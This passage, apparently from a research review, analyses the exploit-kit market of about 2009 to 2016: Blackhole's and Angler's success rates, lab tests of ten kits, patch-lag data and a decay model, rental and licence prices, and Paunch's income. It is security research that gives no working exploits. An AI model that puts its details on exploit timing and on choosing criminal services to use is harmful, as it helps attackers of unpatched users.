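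By July 2015, Flash accounted for almost 75 percent of the exploits that Angler sent to visitors. A single flaw in Internet Explorer, discovered in 2014, accounted for just over 20 percent, and Silverlight for about 2 percent. Biasini describes these figures in different places as shares of exploits, infections and users, but they are probably all shares of the same total, since they add up to nearly 100 percent.

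Talos saw no Java exploits in July, which surprised Biasini because many people still had old, vulnerable versions of Java. Sophos had earlier found none in Angler's recent exploit pages or among the malware it collected in April.

Flash's 75 percent share in the Talos data may have been unusually high, given that month's two Flash zero-days. In Sophos's April data, Flash was responsible for only 41 percent of the malware delivered. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Talos counted exploits sent and Sophos counted malware that arrived. Sophos also warns that its results depended as much on the software victims had as on the kit. Still, the gap is consistent with Angler relying on whichever exploits worked best at the time.

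### Success rates for Blackhole and Angler

Kit sellers usually advertised success rates of 15 to 25 percent, according to Allodi and colleagues. Jones says kit authors made unlikely claims for their own kits and played down their competitors' results.

The usual estimate of Blackhole's success rate is 9 to 14 percent. Grier and colleagues took it from published screenshots of the control panels that Blackhole's customers used, and they call the evidence anecdotal. Nobody knows how typical those customers were. The numbers also came from the seller's own software, and Allodi and colleagues distrusted kits' statistics because a developer might be tempted to exaggerate them. But the rates in the screenshots are lower than most of the advertised rates, so exaggeration may not have been a large problem here.

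Jones gives a much higher figure for Blackhole, reporting that its Java exploits succeeded as much as 80 percent of the time, while rates in the low teens were typical of older exploits. Kerner, in *Black Hat Digs Into Black Hole Web Exploit Toolkit*, turns this into a claim about the kit as a whole, writing that its success rate began to climb in late 2011, from between 12 and 14 percent to as much as 80 percent.

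The whole kit almost certainly did not infect 80 percent of its visitors. Grier and colleagues cite Jones's work as one of three sources for the range of 9 to 14 percent, and another of the three dates from May 2012, after the supposed climb. Jones does not say what the 80 percent is a share of. It most likely covers only visitors to whom the kit sent a Java exploit, most of whom would have had a vulnerable version. If 15 percent of all visitors were in that group and the exploit worked on 80 percent of them, Java would add 12 percentage points to the kit's overall rate, so both figures could be correct.

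Angler's figure of 40 percent has a similar problem. Cisco's midyear report defines it as the share of people reaching an Angler exploit page who became infected, and gives an average of 20 percent for other widely used kits in 2014. In an October 2015 post, Biasini applied the figure only to people who had received an exploit, but in the conclusion applied it to everyone who reached Angler's servers. Neither the report nor the post explains how Cisco determined that a computer was infected.

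The 13-hour log from one of Angler's servers shows how much the definition matters. More than 90,000 addresses received an Angler page, but only about 9,000 received an exploit. If 40 percent of those 9,000 became infected, there were about 3,600 infections, or 4 percent of the addresses that received a page. If 40 percent of all 90,000 had become infected, there would have been 36,000 infections, four times the number of addresses that received an exploit, so at least for this server, the 40 percent rate can only refer to addresses that received an exploit.

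For the same reason, the figures for Blackhole and Angler do not show which kit was better. Angler looks about three or four times as effective as Blackhole if its rate is taken as 40 percent, but less than half as effective if it is taken as 4 percent. The panels that produced Blackhole's figure presumably counted every visitor who reached the kit, but the published accounts do not explain how the panels treated visitors who received no exploit.

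The visitors also differed. A customer who sent a kit only Internet Explorer users from chosen countries would get a higher success rate than one who sent it everybody, even with identical exploits. The software on people's computers also changed between the Blackhole figures, from 2011 and 2012, and Cisco's research on Angler, from December 2014 to May 2015. Cisco's comparison of Angler with other kits is a little better because Cisco produced both numbers, but it compares different periods, and Cisco does not say whether the kits received similar visitors.

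### Laboratory tests of ten kits

A laboratory test can avoid these problems by sending every kit the same visitors. Allodi and colleagues designed a second experiment to do this after their first failed. They had gathered 34 kits leaked from the criminal market and chose ten that worked, released between 2007 and 2011. The ten included MPack, Eleonore and CrimePack, but neither Blackhole nor Angler.

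The targets were virtual machines running Windows XP, Vista or Windows 7. The researchers collected 247 versions of five programs: 122 of Firefox, 54 of Flash, 49 of Java, 17 of Adobe Reader and 5 of Internet Explorer. They combined these at random, but all the software on a machine had to come from the same two-year period, so no machine had a new browser alongside a six-year-old copy of Flash. A program could also be missing. The researchers made 30 combinations for each period, and the periods overlapped, with one covering 2006 to 2008 and the next 2007 to 2009. Each version of Windows received only software from a six-year span around its release.

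Each machine opened a kit's exploit page and stayed there for 60 seconds. The kits delivered a harmless program instead of real malware. It reported to the researchers' server when it ran, so they could count infections without relying on the kits' statistics. The researchers restored the machine to its earlier state before testing the next kit, so all ten kits attacked identical computers. They also cleared the kits' records of past visitors when necessary, because some kits did not attack the same address twice.

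The kits did about equally well against software from 2005 to 2009. They did noticeably worse against software from 2008 to 2010, and most infected almost no machines with newer software. Eleonore had the best result for any period, infecting more than 100 machines with software from 2006 to 2008, about half of those tested. Each kit's exploits stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the kits did worse because newer software no longer had the flaws they could use.

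Some kits lasted much longer than others:

- CrimePack and Shaman's Dream were the only kits that still infected machines with software from 2010 to 2012. Against software from 2008 onwards, Shaman's Dream did up to twice as well as Eleonore, although it was two years older.
- Bleeding Life, released in 2010, did best against software from 2009 to 2011, where it infected more than twice as many machines as it did with older software. Against anything later it failed completely.
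- Six kits, including MPack, produced identical results in every period. Allodi and colleagues suspect that they contained the same exploits, either because their authors had copied one another or because one author was selling the same product under several names. One of the six came out in 2010 but did no better than MPack, which was about three years older.

A buyer could therefore easily end up with a kit that was already out of date, even if it had been released recently. Good kits also needed new exploits within a few years.

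Eleonore's 50 percent measures its success against the researchers' test machines, not real visitors. The researchers were equally likely to pick any version of a program, whereas real users tend to cluster on a few. They also tested machines with old and new software equally often, although old machines become rarer over time. They left out Chrome, which first appeared partway through the period they studied. They chose each machine's software from the same two-year period, a rule based on what they call folk knowledge, and they acknowledge that a different rule might have changed which kits seemed to last.

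Some machines may not have had the intended software either. The automatic check flagged 21 percent of Flash installations and 6 percent of Adobe Reader installations as failed, but the researchers could not tell how many really had. If most had, the experiment would have understated how well Flash exploits worked. The Java results would have been unaffected, because Java almost always installed correctly.

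The method also relied on exploits behaving the same way on a virtual machine as on a real one. Allodi and colleagues knew of no kit whose exploits checked for a virtual machine. Angler's exploit page did check by 2015, so the same test would have recorded no infections from one of the most successful kits of its time.

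## How slow patching kept known exploits working

According to Jones, every Java flaw that Blackhole attacked already had a fix when the kit's author added an exploit for it. The exploits succeeded so often because many people had not installed the fixes. Patch lag, the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine, often lasted months and sometimes years.

### How long computers went without fixes

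Nappa, Johnson and colleagues measured patch lag on 8.4 million Windows computers in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015). The computers' owners used Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data with the company, which recorded the program files that arrived on each computer. The researchers used the files' version numbers to work out when a computer received a vulnerable version of a program and when it first received a fixed one. Their data ran from 2008 to 2012 and covered 1,593 flaws in ten programs, including Flash and Adobe Reader but not Java or Internet Explorer.

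Software vendors usually released fixes promptly. For 77 percent of the flaws, the fix began to appear on computers within a week of public disclosure, and sometimes before it. The fixes took much longer to reach the rest of the computers.

| Program | Days until half of vulnerable computers had the fix | Share of updates that got that far | Days until 90% had it | Share of updates that got that far |
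|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 100% | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 91% | 179 | 39% |
| Microsoft Word | 79 | 100% | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 90% | 219 | 13% |
| Flash | 247 | 59% | 689 | 5% |

These day counts are medians, and they exclude updates that had not reached the patching threshold when the study ended. Flash's median of 247 days therefore covers only the faster three fifths of its updates, although some of the others may have come out too late to reach the threshold in time.

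Other features of the data make people look slower to patch than they were. The records did not show when someone removed a program from a computer, so that computer still counted as vulnerable. They also included programs that people had installed and forgotten. An earlier study of browsers in active use found that 97 percent of Chrome copies had a new version within 21 days, whereas Nappa and colleagues found that an update took 447 days to reach 95 percent of computers. A kit could attack only software that a visitor's browser would run, so forgotten copies mattered less to criminals than these figures suggest.

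For 54 of the flaws, the researchers also had a date for the first known exploit. On that date, a median of 86 percent of the affected computers were still vulnerable. The true share was probably higher, because antivirus companies often detect an exploit only some time after criminals start using it. Symantec had seen 13 of the 54 in real attacks. The dates for the other 41 came from a public archive of exploit code, some of which criminals may never have used. The results for the 13 were similar, with more than half of the computers still vulnerable in all but one case. Dumitraș (2015), in *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching*, a summary by one of the researchers, notes that these figures measure the opportunity for attack, since antivirus software or other defences might have protected an unpatched computer.

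### Outdated Java in 2013

In March 2013, the security company Websense checked the Java versions available to browsers on tens of millions of computers that its products protected. Only 5.5 percent of the browsers with Java had a current version, according to CIO's *Most Java-enabled browsers vulnerable to widespread Java exploits, Websense says* (2013). Oracle, which makes Java, had released the current versions just three weeks earlier, so that figure alone could exaggerate how slowly people patched. But about 71 percent of the browsers were open to a flaw that Oracle had fixed the previous August, and four exploit kits, including Blackhole, had an exploit for it. About half of the Java versions were more than two years out of date, according to SecurityWeek's *Unpatched Java Versions Remain Widely Used*.

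Websense counted only copies of Java that a browser could use, so forgotten copies did not inflate its results. But its customers were mostly businesses, which may have been slower to update than other people. CIOL's *New Java and flash research shows dangerous update gap* reports that in August 2013 only 19 percent of the business computers Websense monitored had the version of Java released in June. *Java under attack*, by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, puts the share at 42.5 percent among its own customers, who included home users, about six weeks after the release. The companies counted different things, but a gap that wide suggests many businesses were delaying the update.

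Some old flaws stayed useful to attackers for years. Oracle fixed one Java flaw in June 2012, and attacks on it began in early July. In August 2013 it still accounted for 20 percent of the Java attacks that Kaspersky Lab detected. In late 2015 Microsoft still detected exploits for it more often than for any other Java flaw, although Java attacks had become rare by then.

### Why updates took so long

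A typical Windows user had to use 14 separate update systems, one for Windows and 13 for other software, according to earlier research that Nappa and colleagues cite. Updating a browser did not update its copy of Java. A single automatic system worked well for Windows itself. After Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default, the share of users with all the available Windows fixes rose from less than 5 percent to about 90 percent.

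Adobe began updating Flash without asking the user in March 2012. Versions with these silent updates took a median of 107 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, compared with 158 days for versions that people had to update themselves. That 51-day difference is smaller than one might expect from automatic updating. Both figures are lower than the 247 days for all Flash updates together, and the paper does not explain why, so the difference between them is more informative than either number.

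Many computers had several copies of the same flaw. Printer software sometimes installed an old version of Adobe Reader so people could read the manual. Half the computers in the study had one copy of Flash in the browser and another inside Adobe AIR, a program that runs web applications on the desktop. Installing a new version of Java did not always remove the old one, which stayed on the computer in case the new one caused problems. The State of Hawaii's notice *Java Exploits* (2013) warned that attackers could use the version left behind.

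One 2011 flaw affected both Flash and Reader, because Reader contained a component that played Flash files inside PDFs. Fixes for Flash began to reach computers three days after the flaw became public, and fixes for Reader began to arrive after nine days. Half of the vulnerable computers had the Reader fix after 152 days. A person who updated only Flash might reasonably have thought the problem was solved, even though a malicious PDF could still infect the computer.

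Businesses also waited because they preferred to test updates first, in case a new version of Java broke the programs they depended on. According to IBM, removing Java was impractical for the same reason. Route Fifty's *Why is Java so risky?* (2013) cites Websense data in which 79 percent of Java installations worldwide were Java 6 or older, which Oracle no longer supported. On US government computers, the share was 77 percent, and 52 different versions of Java were installed.

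### A patching curve

A simple model shows what these delays were worth to a kit's author. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix every T days. The share still vulnerable t days after the fix comes out is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An exploit that arrives on day D finds a share of 2^(−D/T) still open to attack. If the author drops an exploit once the share falls to some minimum m, its useful life in days is

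L = T × log₂(1/m) − D

For Flash, with T = 247, 96 percent of machines are still vulnerable when an exploit arrives two weeks after the fix. That share does not fall to 10 percent until day 820, so the exploit remains useful for about 806 days. For Chrome, with T = 15, 52 percent of machines are still vulnerable after two weeks, and the exploit remains useful for about 36 days.

The studies of Java also give rough values of T. Kaspersky Lab's figure of 42.5 percent after six weeks gives a T of about 56 days. ADTmag's *Study* (2013) reports that fewer than 3 percent of Websense's business users had Oracle's April 2013 update after a week, just over 4 percent after two weeks and nearly 7 percent after a month, which gives a T of about 290 days.

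| Software and users | T in days | Still vulnerable on day 7 | On day 30 | On day 180 | Day on which 10% remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 72% | 25% | Under 0.1% | 50 |
| Java, Kaspersky Lab's customers | 56 | 92% | 69% | 11% | 186 |
| Flash | 247 | 98% | 92% | 60% | 820 |
| Java, Websense's business customers | 290 | 98% | 93% | 65% | 963 |

Real patching slows down more over time than it does in the model. In the model, Chrome patches reach 90 percent of machines on day 50, but in the study this took 246 days. Some people update at once and others hardly ever do, so after the first few weeks, most of the unpatched machines belong to people who are slow to update. The model therefore probably understates how long an exploit could keep working. The Java values are also uncertain, because each is extrapolated over several months from a few weeks of data.

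Even so, the table helps explain why Blackhole could do well with flaws from 2010 and earlier. When updates spread as slowly as they did for Flash, a kit author who took a month to add an exploit instead of a week lost only 6 percent of the potential victims. With Chrome, the same delay would have cost almost two thirds of them. (Software that its maker runs centrally, such as a hosted AI model, has no curve of this kind, since one change reaches every user.)

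### How quickly kits added new flaws

According to Jones, kit authors were adding exploits sooner after each fix by 2012 because they had seen that newer exploits infected more people. Klijnsma, a researcher who studied exploit kits, told SecurityWeek that kit developers usually worked out how to exploit a newly fixed flaw by taking the update apart to see what it changed. They also copied exploits from rival kits, sometimes so badly that the copies did not work.

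Angler was especially quick. In October 2014 it was exploiting a Flash flaw a week after Adobe fixed it. Kafeine, a French researcher who tracked the kits, called this "really, really fast" in a news story archived by Vulners, a database of software flaws. The fastest case Kafeine could remember before that, from earlier the same year, took about three weeks. Paganini (2015) reports in *The recently Patched Flash flaw exploited by Angler EK to serve malware* that Angler took about two weeks to add another Flash flaw in May 2015. Adobe fixed a third on 28 December 2015, and researchers identified an exploit for it in Angler on 26 January 2016. These dates show when researchers found the exploits, so Angler may have added them earlier. News reports also tend to cover the quickest cases, and three examples cannot establish a typical delay.

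Zero-days were less common. Blackhole added one for Internet Explorer in 2012, but its developers had adapted it from an exploit that somebody else was already using. In early 2013, one of the most successful sellers, the owner of Blackhole and Cool, announced a budget of $100,000 to buy flaws in browsers and plugins.

Trend Micro counted 17 flaws that exploit kits began targeting in 2015, 13 of them in Flash. Fourteen had fixes before criminals exploited them widely, and the other three were zero-days. Three looks too low, because Qualys' *2nd Flash 0-day found in Angler Exploit Kit* describes two Flash flaws that Angler exploited in January before Adobe had fixed them, and Angler used at least two more in July. The count may depend on how widely criminals had to use an exploit before Trend Micro included it. Either way, most of the year's new exploits targeted flaws that already had a fix.

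The two July flaws came from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Someone broke into its network and published its files, which included working exploits for Flash flaws that Adobe did not know about. The files also contained instructions for using the first exploit, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#BlackHat* reports that these helped kit authors add it in record time.

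F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, began detecting more Flash exploits among its customers on 6 July 2015. Adobe released a fix for the first flaw (CVE-2015-5119 in the public catalogue of flaws) on 8 July, and detections started to fall about two days later. They rose again that weekend, when Angler began exploiting the second flaw (CVE-2015-5122), which Adobe had not yet fixed. At least five kits eventually used the second flaw, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Zeus News' *Exploit Integration* (2015) reports that researchers found it in another kit, Spartan, in September, well after Adobe had fixed it.

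Biasini links Angler's largest traffic peaks that July to the two flaws. Those peaks were in requests to its servers, so they do not show that the exploits infected a larger share of visitors. The number of websites sending visitors to Angler peaked at the same times, perhaps because customers sent the kit more people while it had an exploit that nobody could have patched. The number of servers did not grow, which suggests that the existing ones had spare capacity.

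F-Secure's figures are also hard to reconcile with a patch lag of 247 days. Flash updates may have become much faster since 2012, or criminals may have sent fewer visitors to the exploit once the fix was out. Detection counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they depend on both how many people reached an exploit and how many were vulnerable.

### Why a few flaws drew most of the attacks

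Kit authors had many flaws to choose from, but most of the successful attacks used only a few. Krebs on Security (2010) published the control panels of two kits. The same Java flaw accounted for nearly 60 percent of successful attacks in one and more than two thirds in the other, a copy of CrimePack.

Allodi (2015), in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, looked for the same pattern in 75.7 million attacks on 374 flaws, which Symantec recorded between 2009 and 2012. The most attacked tenth of the flaws drew 96.5 percent of the attacks on Windows and 91.3 percent of those on browsers. For plugins, the category that mattered most to exploit kits, the figure was 31 percent. Allodi suggests that people seldom updated plugins, so old exploits kept working and attacks stayed spread across many flaws. Java flaws published from 2010 onwards did fit the general pattern, but there were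 few to analyse.

Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, explain the concentration by the cost of writing exploits. In their model, the value of an exploit is

n × r − c

where n is the number of machines it can still infect, r is the income from each and c is the cost of developing and using it. A second exploit for the same software adds little while the first still works on most machines. The attacker should therefore keep the old one until enough people have installed the fix.

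Allodi and Massacci tested this by comparing the flaws used against computers that Symantec had seen attacked more than once. Until about 800 days after the first attack, a repeat attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a new one. The median wait for an exploit of a different flaw was 454 days for plugins, 214 for Internet Explorer and 117 for server software. That order fits the model if people updated plugins most slowly and servers fastest, which they assumed but had no data on. One exception supports the argument about cost. Attackers used two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, and the published exploit for one was little more than the exploit for the other with its variables renamed.

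Kit authors replaced Java exploits much faster in 2012 and 2013. Kaspersky Lab found that attacks on one flaw rose as attacks on the previous one fell, often within a few months. Researchers reported 161 new Java flaws in the year to August 2013, up from 51 the year before, which may have made replacements easier to find. Six of those flaws accounted for about 48 percent of the Java attacks Kaspersky Lab detected.

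Flaws that nobody attacked could still be dangerous. Suppose 100 people have two unpatched flaws in Java and a kit has an exploit for the first. The records will contain 100 attacks on the first flaw and none on the second. If everyone fixes the first, the kit's author can write an exploit for the second and reach the same 100 people. Fixing the most attacked flaw stops most current attacks, but only until kits add an exploit for another flaw.

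A more lasting defence has to deal with a whole class of flaws. Oracle took this approach in January 2013, when it made Java ask by default before running an applet. This made applet flaws in general harder to exploit, including those nobody had found yet. But the protection also came as an update, and nearly two thirds of the browsers Websense checked that March had a version of Java more than a year old.

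## How exploitation was sold as a service

Infecting computers through their browsers took working exploits, a server to run them on, a supply of visitors and malware to install. By 2012 a criminal could buy any of these. Sellers offered a licence for a kit, a server with a kit already running on it, or finished infections. Exploit kits sold well, but researchers disagree about how much cybercrime came to depend on bought services.

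### Who did what

An exploit author wrote code to attack a flaw, and a kit author combined several exploits in one package. A traffic seller brought in visitors, and the customer supplied the malware. Either the customer or the kit's seller ran the server, depending on what the customer had bought.

The roles often overlapped. Blackhole's author wrote the kit, rented out servers and paid other people for exploits. But the work called for different skills, and the market let people get by with only one, such as exploiting Java flaws or emptying bank accounts.

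Smaller businesses sold extras to the same customers. *EKHUNTER* (Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues, 2015), a study of the kits' code, mentions one service that helped malware get past antivirus programs for $150 a month and another that charged by the file.

### Licences

A licence was the most basic product. The buyer installed the kit's software on a server and then had to find visitors, malware and replacements for any domains that defenders blocked. The licence spared the buyer only the work of writing exploits and the software around them. A licence for Phoenix cost $400 in November 2009 and covered a single domain. By October 2011 prices started at $2,200, according to Grier and colleagues, who do not explain the increase.

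Szappanos (2012), a researcher at Sophos, reproduces Blackhole's price list. A licence cost $700 for three months, $1,000 for six months or $1,500 for a year, including all updates during that time. Moving the licence to a new domain cost $20. These prices stayed the same from August 2010 to the autumn of 2012, although the kit went through about ten versions.

Kit authors had to protect their products from piracy. Blackhole's author encrypted the code with ionCube, a commercial program for protecting web software, and each copy ran only on servers named in a built-in list. Szappanos found encryption in only nine of 55 kits. A leaked copy of Blackhole listed 28 permitted servers, while copies of three other kits listed between one and three. Szappanos takes the longer list as a sign of Blackhole's popularity, but all 28 servers could have belonged to one large customer or to the author's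 own rental business.

### Rented servers

Blackhole's author also rented out servers with the kit installed, for $200 a week or $500 for 31 days. The price included a domain and technical support, so the customer needed only malware and visitors. The seller limited how many visitors a customer could send, and charged $35 for each change of domain. The median lifetime of an exploit domain in 2012 was 2.5 hours, and a customer who paid for a new domain that often would have spent more than $10,000 a month. Heavy users must have had a cheaper source of domains or a better deal than the advertised prices.

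Grier and colleagues report rents from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and say they cannot explain why the range is so narrow. "An hour" is almost certainly a mistake for "a day". The list that Szappanos reproduces offers a "24-hour test" for $50, and Softpedia (2011) reported the same price for 24 hours. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the criminal economy that Grier co-wrote, also gives $50 a day.

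With that correction, the daily price falls from $50 for a one-day rental to about $29 for a week and $16 for a month, a normal discount for renting longer. If $50 had bought only an hour, a month would have cost as much as ten hours. Hourly rental may have existed later, since Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) says that criminals could rent kits by the hour, but it gives no hourly price and does not connect the claim with Blackhole.

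### Finished infections

The most complete service also found the visitors. The customer supplied a malware file and paid for each computer that ran it. Grier and colleagues call this Traffic-PPI, where PPI stands for pay-per-install. The service bought visitors from website owners, sent them to an exploit kit and installed the customer's file. It could use somebody else's kit, so it did not need its own exploits.

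One such service, SellMeYourTraffic, paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits and accepted visitors of any quality, including people who had clicked by accident. Its redirects led to Blackhole. Traffbiz, the Russian service with the booby-trapped banner, paid $1.60 per thousand visits from Russia.

Infections cost buyers far more than visits did. Thomas and colleagues list prices of $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in the United States and Britain, $20 to $160 in the rest of Europe, and less than $10 elsewhere. These prices come from an earlier study of the whole pay-per-install market, so they also cover computers infected through pirated software and spam.

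A rough calculation shows when it made sense to buy infections instead of renting a server. Suppose that a thousand visits cost p dollars, a server costs R dollars a month, the customer sends it N visits a month, and a share s of visitors become infected. A thousand infections then cost

C = (p + 1000 × R / N) / s

The table uses the highest traffic price (p = $3), the monthly Blackhole rent (R = $500) and a 10 percent success rate, near the bottom of the 9 to 14 percent range reported for Blackhole.

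| Visits per month | Infections per month | Cost per thousand infections |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | $197 |
| 71,000 | 7,100 | $100 |
| 300,000 | 30,000 | $47 |

On these assumptions, someone who wanted 3,000 American computers a month would have paid less by buying access to machines that were already infected, even at $180 per thousand, while someone who wanted 30,000 could have roughly halved the cost by renting a server. This may be one reason both products were on sale at the same time. The exact figures are unreliable because they combine prices from different years, and American visitors may well have cost more than $3 per thousand.

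### Paunch's business

The best information on a kit seller's income is about Paunch, who created Blackhole. After his arrest, Group-IB, a Russian security company that had helped the police, said he had more than 1,000 customers and was earning $50,000 a month. KrebsOnSecurity (2013), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported these figures and said the kit rented for $500 to $700 a month. For another $50 a month, customers could rent a service that disguised their malware from antivirus programs.

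Group-IB's figures of 1,000 customers and $50,000 a month are inconsistent if all the customers were active at once. A thousand people renting servers at $500 a month would have paid $500,000 a month, ten times the reported income. Even a thousand annual licences would have brought in $125,000 a month. An income of $50,000 a month corresponds to about 100 rented servers or 400 annual licences. The 1,000 probably included everyone who had ever bought the kit, although the $50,000 may also have been profit.

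The Russian Interior Ministry estimated that Paunch and his gang had earned more than 70 million roubles in all, or about $2.3 million. That is reasonably close to Group-IB's figure of $50,000 a month, which comes to $1.9 million over the 38 months from Blackhole's release to the arrest. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both organisations had worked on the case and neither explained how it reached its estimate.

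Paunch also ran a much more expensive kit called Cool. He told KrebsOnSecurity that it cost $10,000 a month, and members of a closed criminal forum mentioned the same price. In January 2013 only two gangs appeared to be using it. If both paid full price, Cool brought in $20,000 a month, the same amount as 40 customers renting Blackhole servers.

Those gangs were paying to get new exploits early. In October 2012 the researcher Kafeine reported that Cool was using a Windows flaw first seen in Duqu, a worm that experts linked to the sabotage program Stuxnet. About a week later, the exploit appeared in Blackhole. The same thing happened with a Java exploit in November. Kafeine guessed from this pattern that one author or team was behind both kits, and Paunch confirmed it. Once defenders learned about an exploit, it was worth less to Cool's customers, but it still worked on the many computers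 without the fix, so Paunch could sell it again to Blackhole's customers.

Some of these exploits came from outside sellers. Soon after Kafeine first wrote about Cool, an associate of Paunch announced on a criminal forum a $100,000 budget for finished exploits, descriptions of unpatched flaws and improvements to public exploits. Sellers had to agree not to provide the same material to anyone else. The broker who handled the purchases, known as J.P. Morgan, later doubled the budget to $200,000. After Paunch's arrest, J.P. Morgan advertised $450,000 for flaws to use in a new kit.

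If Group-IB was right about Paunch's income, the original budget equaled two months of his earnings. But the budget figures come from advertisements, and there is no record of how much the team spent. Advertising a large budget was also good publicity for a kit that cost $10,000 a month.

### How concentrated the market was

In the 2012 data that Grier and colleagues analysed, just over 47 percent of the starting domains led to a kit they could recognise. Blackhole received visitors from 28 percent of all starting domains and Incognito from 10 percent. The table leaves out the 49 percent of domains that led straight to a malware file. The last column shows how many of the 17 malware families that drew the most traffic each kit delivered.

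| Kit | Starting domains | Share of domains tied to a kit | Leading malware families delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhole | 4,828 | 57% | 9 |
| Incognito | 1,779 | 21% | 2 |
| Unidentified kit 1 | 699 | 8% | 5 |
| Sakura | 393 | 5% | 3 |
| CrimePack | 219 | 3% | 0 |
| Unidentified kit 2 | 200 | 2% | 0 |
| Bleeding Life | 188 | 2% | 1 |
| Phoenix | 164 | 2% | 3 |
| Eleonore | 34 | Under 1% | 0 |

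Two kits therefore had more than three quarters of the identifiable market. Blackhole's share of the whole market could have been between 28 and 77 percent, depending on how many of the direct links to malware files came from its customers.

The malware shows that Blackhole, the leading kit, had many customers. Of the exploit domains that used a kit, 77 percent delivered only one family of malware, as we would expect if each domain belonged to a single customer. But Blackhole as a whole delivered at least nine families, including banking password stealers, fake antivirus software and browser hijackers.

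In contrast, 92 percent of Incognito's domains delivered a password stealer called SpyEye. Grier and colleagues found this surprising for a product that anyone could buy. But SpyEye was also for sale, so the domains could have belonged to many separate buyers rather than one big customer.

Grier and colleagues concluded that other kits could take over if one disappeared, but customers may have had to pay more for the replacement. Trend Micro says Neutrino's operators doubled its price from $3,500 to $7,000 a month when Angler, the market leader, began to fade in 2016.

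### The quality of the kits' own code

The criminals who wrote exploit kits made many programming mistakes of their own. Eshete and colleagues collected the server code of 30 kits that had turned up on security researchers' mailing lists over two years. The kits averaged about 3,200 lines of code, and Blackhole had 11,800. They used software to search the code for places where a kit used information from a visitor without checking it, or let someone reach a page without logging in.

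The researchers' software found more than 180 flaws in 16 of the exploit kits they examined, then wrote working exploits for six kits. Depending on the flaw, an investigator could read the kit's statistics on its victims, change its settings or attack the operator's own computer. The team ran these attacks only in a laboratory, since breaking into a criminal's server would normally require legal authority.

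An automatic tool could break into a fifth of the kits in the study's sample, a poor result for products whose developers knew so much about attacking software. But the study does not show that kits were less secure than other web software of the time, because it did not compare them with ordinary programs. Its sample may also have overrepresented badly protected kits, since their code was the easiest to obtain. And the 14 kits in which the tool found nothing may have had other kinds of flaws.

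Blackhole's leak in May 2011 seems to have started with an even simpler mistake, a weak administrator password. Szappanos found a scrambled copy of it among the leaked files, along with a common hacking tool that wasn't part of the kit. Password-cracking software recovered the password in about a third of a second, because it was almost as obvious as "12345". Szappanos's best guess is that an intruder found the login page, guessed the password within 50 attempts, uploaded the hacking tool and copied everything.

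Some security experts expected the leak to produce many new kits based on Blackhole, but none followed. Szappanos attributes this to the encryption, which had replaced the names of functions in the code with meaningless strings. After much work, Szappanos could read most of the program but not run it. The leaked version was also out of date within about a month, when Paunch released the next one, and only paying customers got updates and support. Blackhole remained the leading kit for two more years.

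### Did the market make cybercrime worse?

Thomas and colleagues argue that markets like this one transformed cybercrime. In the 1990s, a spammer chose the goods, sent the emails and shipped the orders. Twenty years later, a seller of counterfeit handbags could rely on a dozen suppliers for services such as fake accounts, web hosting and payment processing. Specialists did each job better and more cheaply, and newcomers needed money more than skill. The survey cites a finding that pay-per-install services distributed at least 60 percent of the most common malware families in 2011.

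Thomas and colleagues also see an opportunity for defenders, because criminals who buy everything depend on their suppliers. If a service becomes too expensive or disappears, the crimes that rely on it may stop being profitable. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knew how many criminals bought these services. An advertised price does not prove that anyone paid it, and some advertisements were scams.

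van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, looked for actual sales. They used copies of eight anonymous online markets, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay, made between 2011 and 2017. These markets are best known for drugs, but they also sold tools and services for cybercrime. The researchers trained software to sort about 44,000 listings into categories. To estimate sales, they counted customer reviews and multiplied each by the item's price at the time, which gives a minimum because not every buyer leaves a review.

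Sales of tools and services to other criminals came to at least $8 million over the period. About 93 percent of that was for cashing out, which includes stolen card details and ways to turn stolen money into spendable cash. Exploits accounted for 115 listings and $17,603 in sales. Half of the exploit listings cost about $5 or less, and the best sellers included malicious Microsoft Office documents. Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that the sale of cybercrime services was "spottier" than earlier work had assumed.

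Their reasoning draws on an economic theory about when businesses buy something rather than make it. In this theory, a standard product that any supplier can provide should be sold on an open market where strangers can trade safely. Anonymous markets made such trade safer by offering reviews and holding buyers' payments until delivery. If all the parts of a profitable crime like ransomware had been for sale, newcomers should have rushed to buy them, and sales should have risen sharply. Sales grew only modestly, so some essential parts were probably still hard to buy.

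This is a reasonable argument about cybercrime in general, but the study says very little about exploit kits. By Group-IB's estimate, Paunch earned nearly three times as much in one month as all the exploit sellers on the eight markets earned in six years. The kits were simply sold elsewhere. Trend Micro says that criminals traded kits in forums rather than marketplaces, and van Wegberg and colleagues note that subscriptions and offers in other languages than English suited the anonymous markets badly. Blackhole was a subscription service with a Russian author. (The sorting software also recognised only 62 percent of exploit listings in a test, but correcting for that would still leave a tiny total.)

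A later study suggests another reason kits may have done better elsewhere. *Go See a Specialist?* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020) found that the seller's profile predicted sales of cybercrime products better than the product's features did. The seller's profile would matter even more for a kit than for a batch of stolen card numbers, because the customer depended on the seller for months of updates. The finding also fits the way customers gathered around a few well-known kits.

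Sales figures can also understate harm, because a cheap service can make very expensive crimes possible. Krebs argued that Paunch's income was misleading in this way, since customers used Blackhole to build networks of computers infected with banking malware. Low sales on the anonymous markets therefore do not prove that the services sold there did little damage.

Neither side can show what would have happened without the market. Most of Paunch's customers probably could not have built and maintained a kit like Blackhole themselves, so the market very likely increased the number of drive-by infections. Its effect on cybercrime as a whole is harder to judge, because some customers would have spread the same malware through email attachments or pirated software instead.

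## What infections earned and what they cost victims

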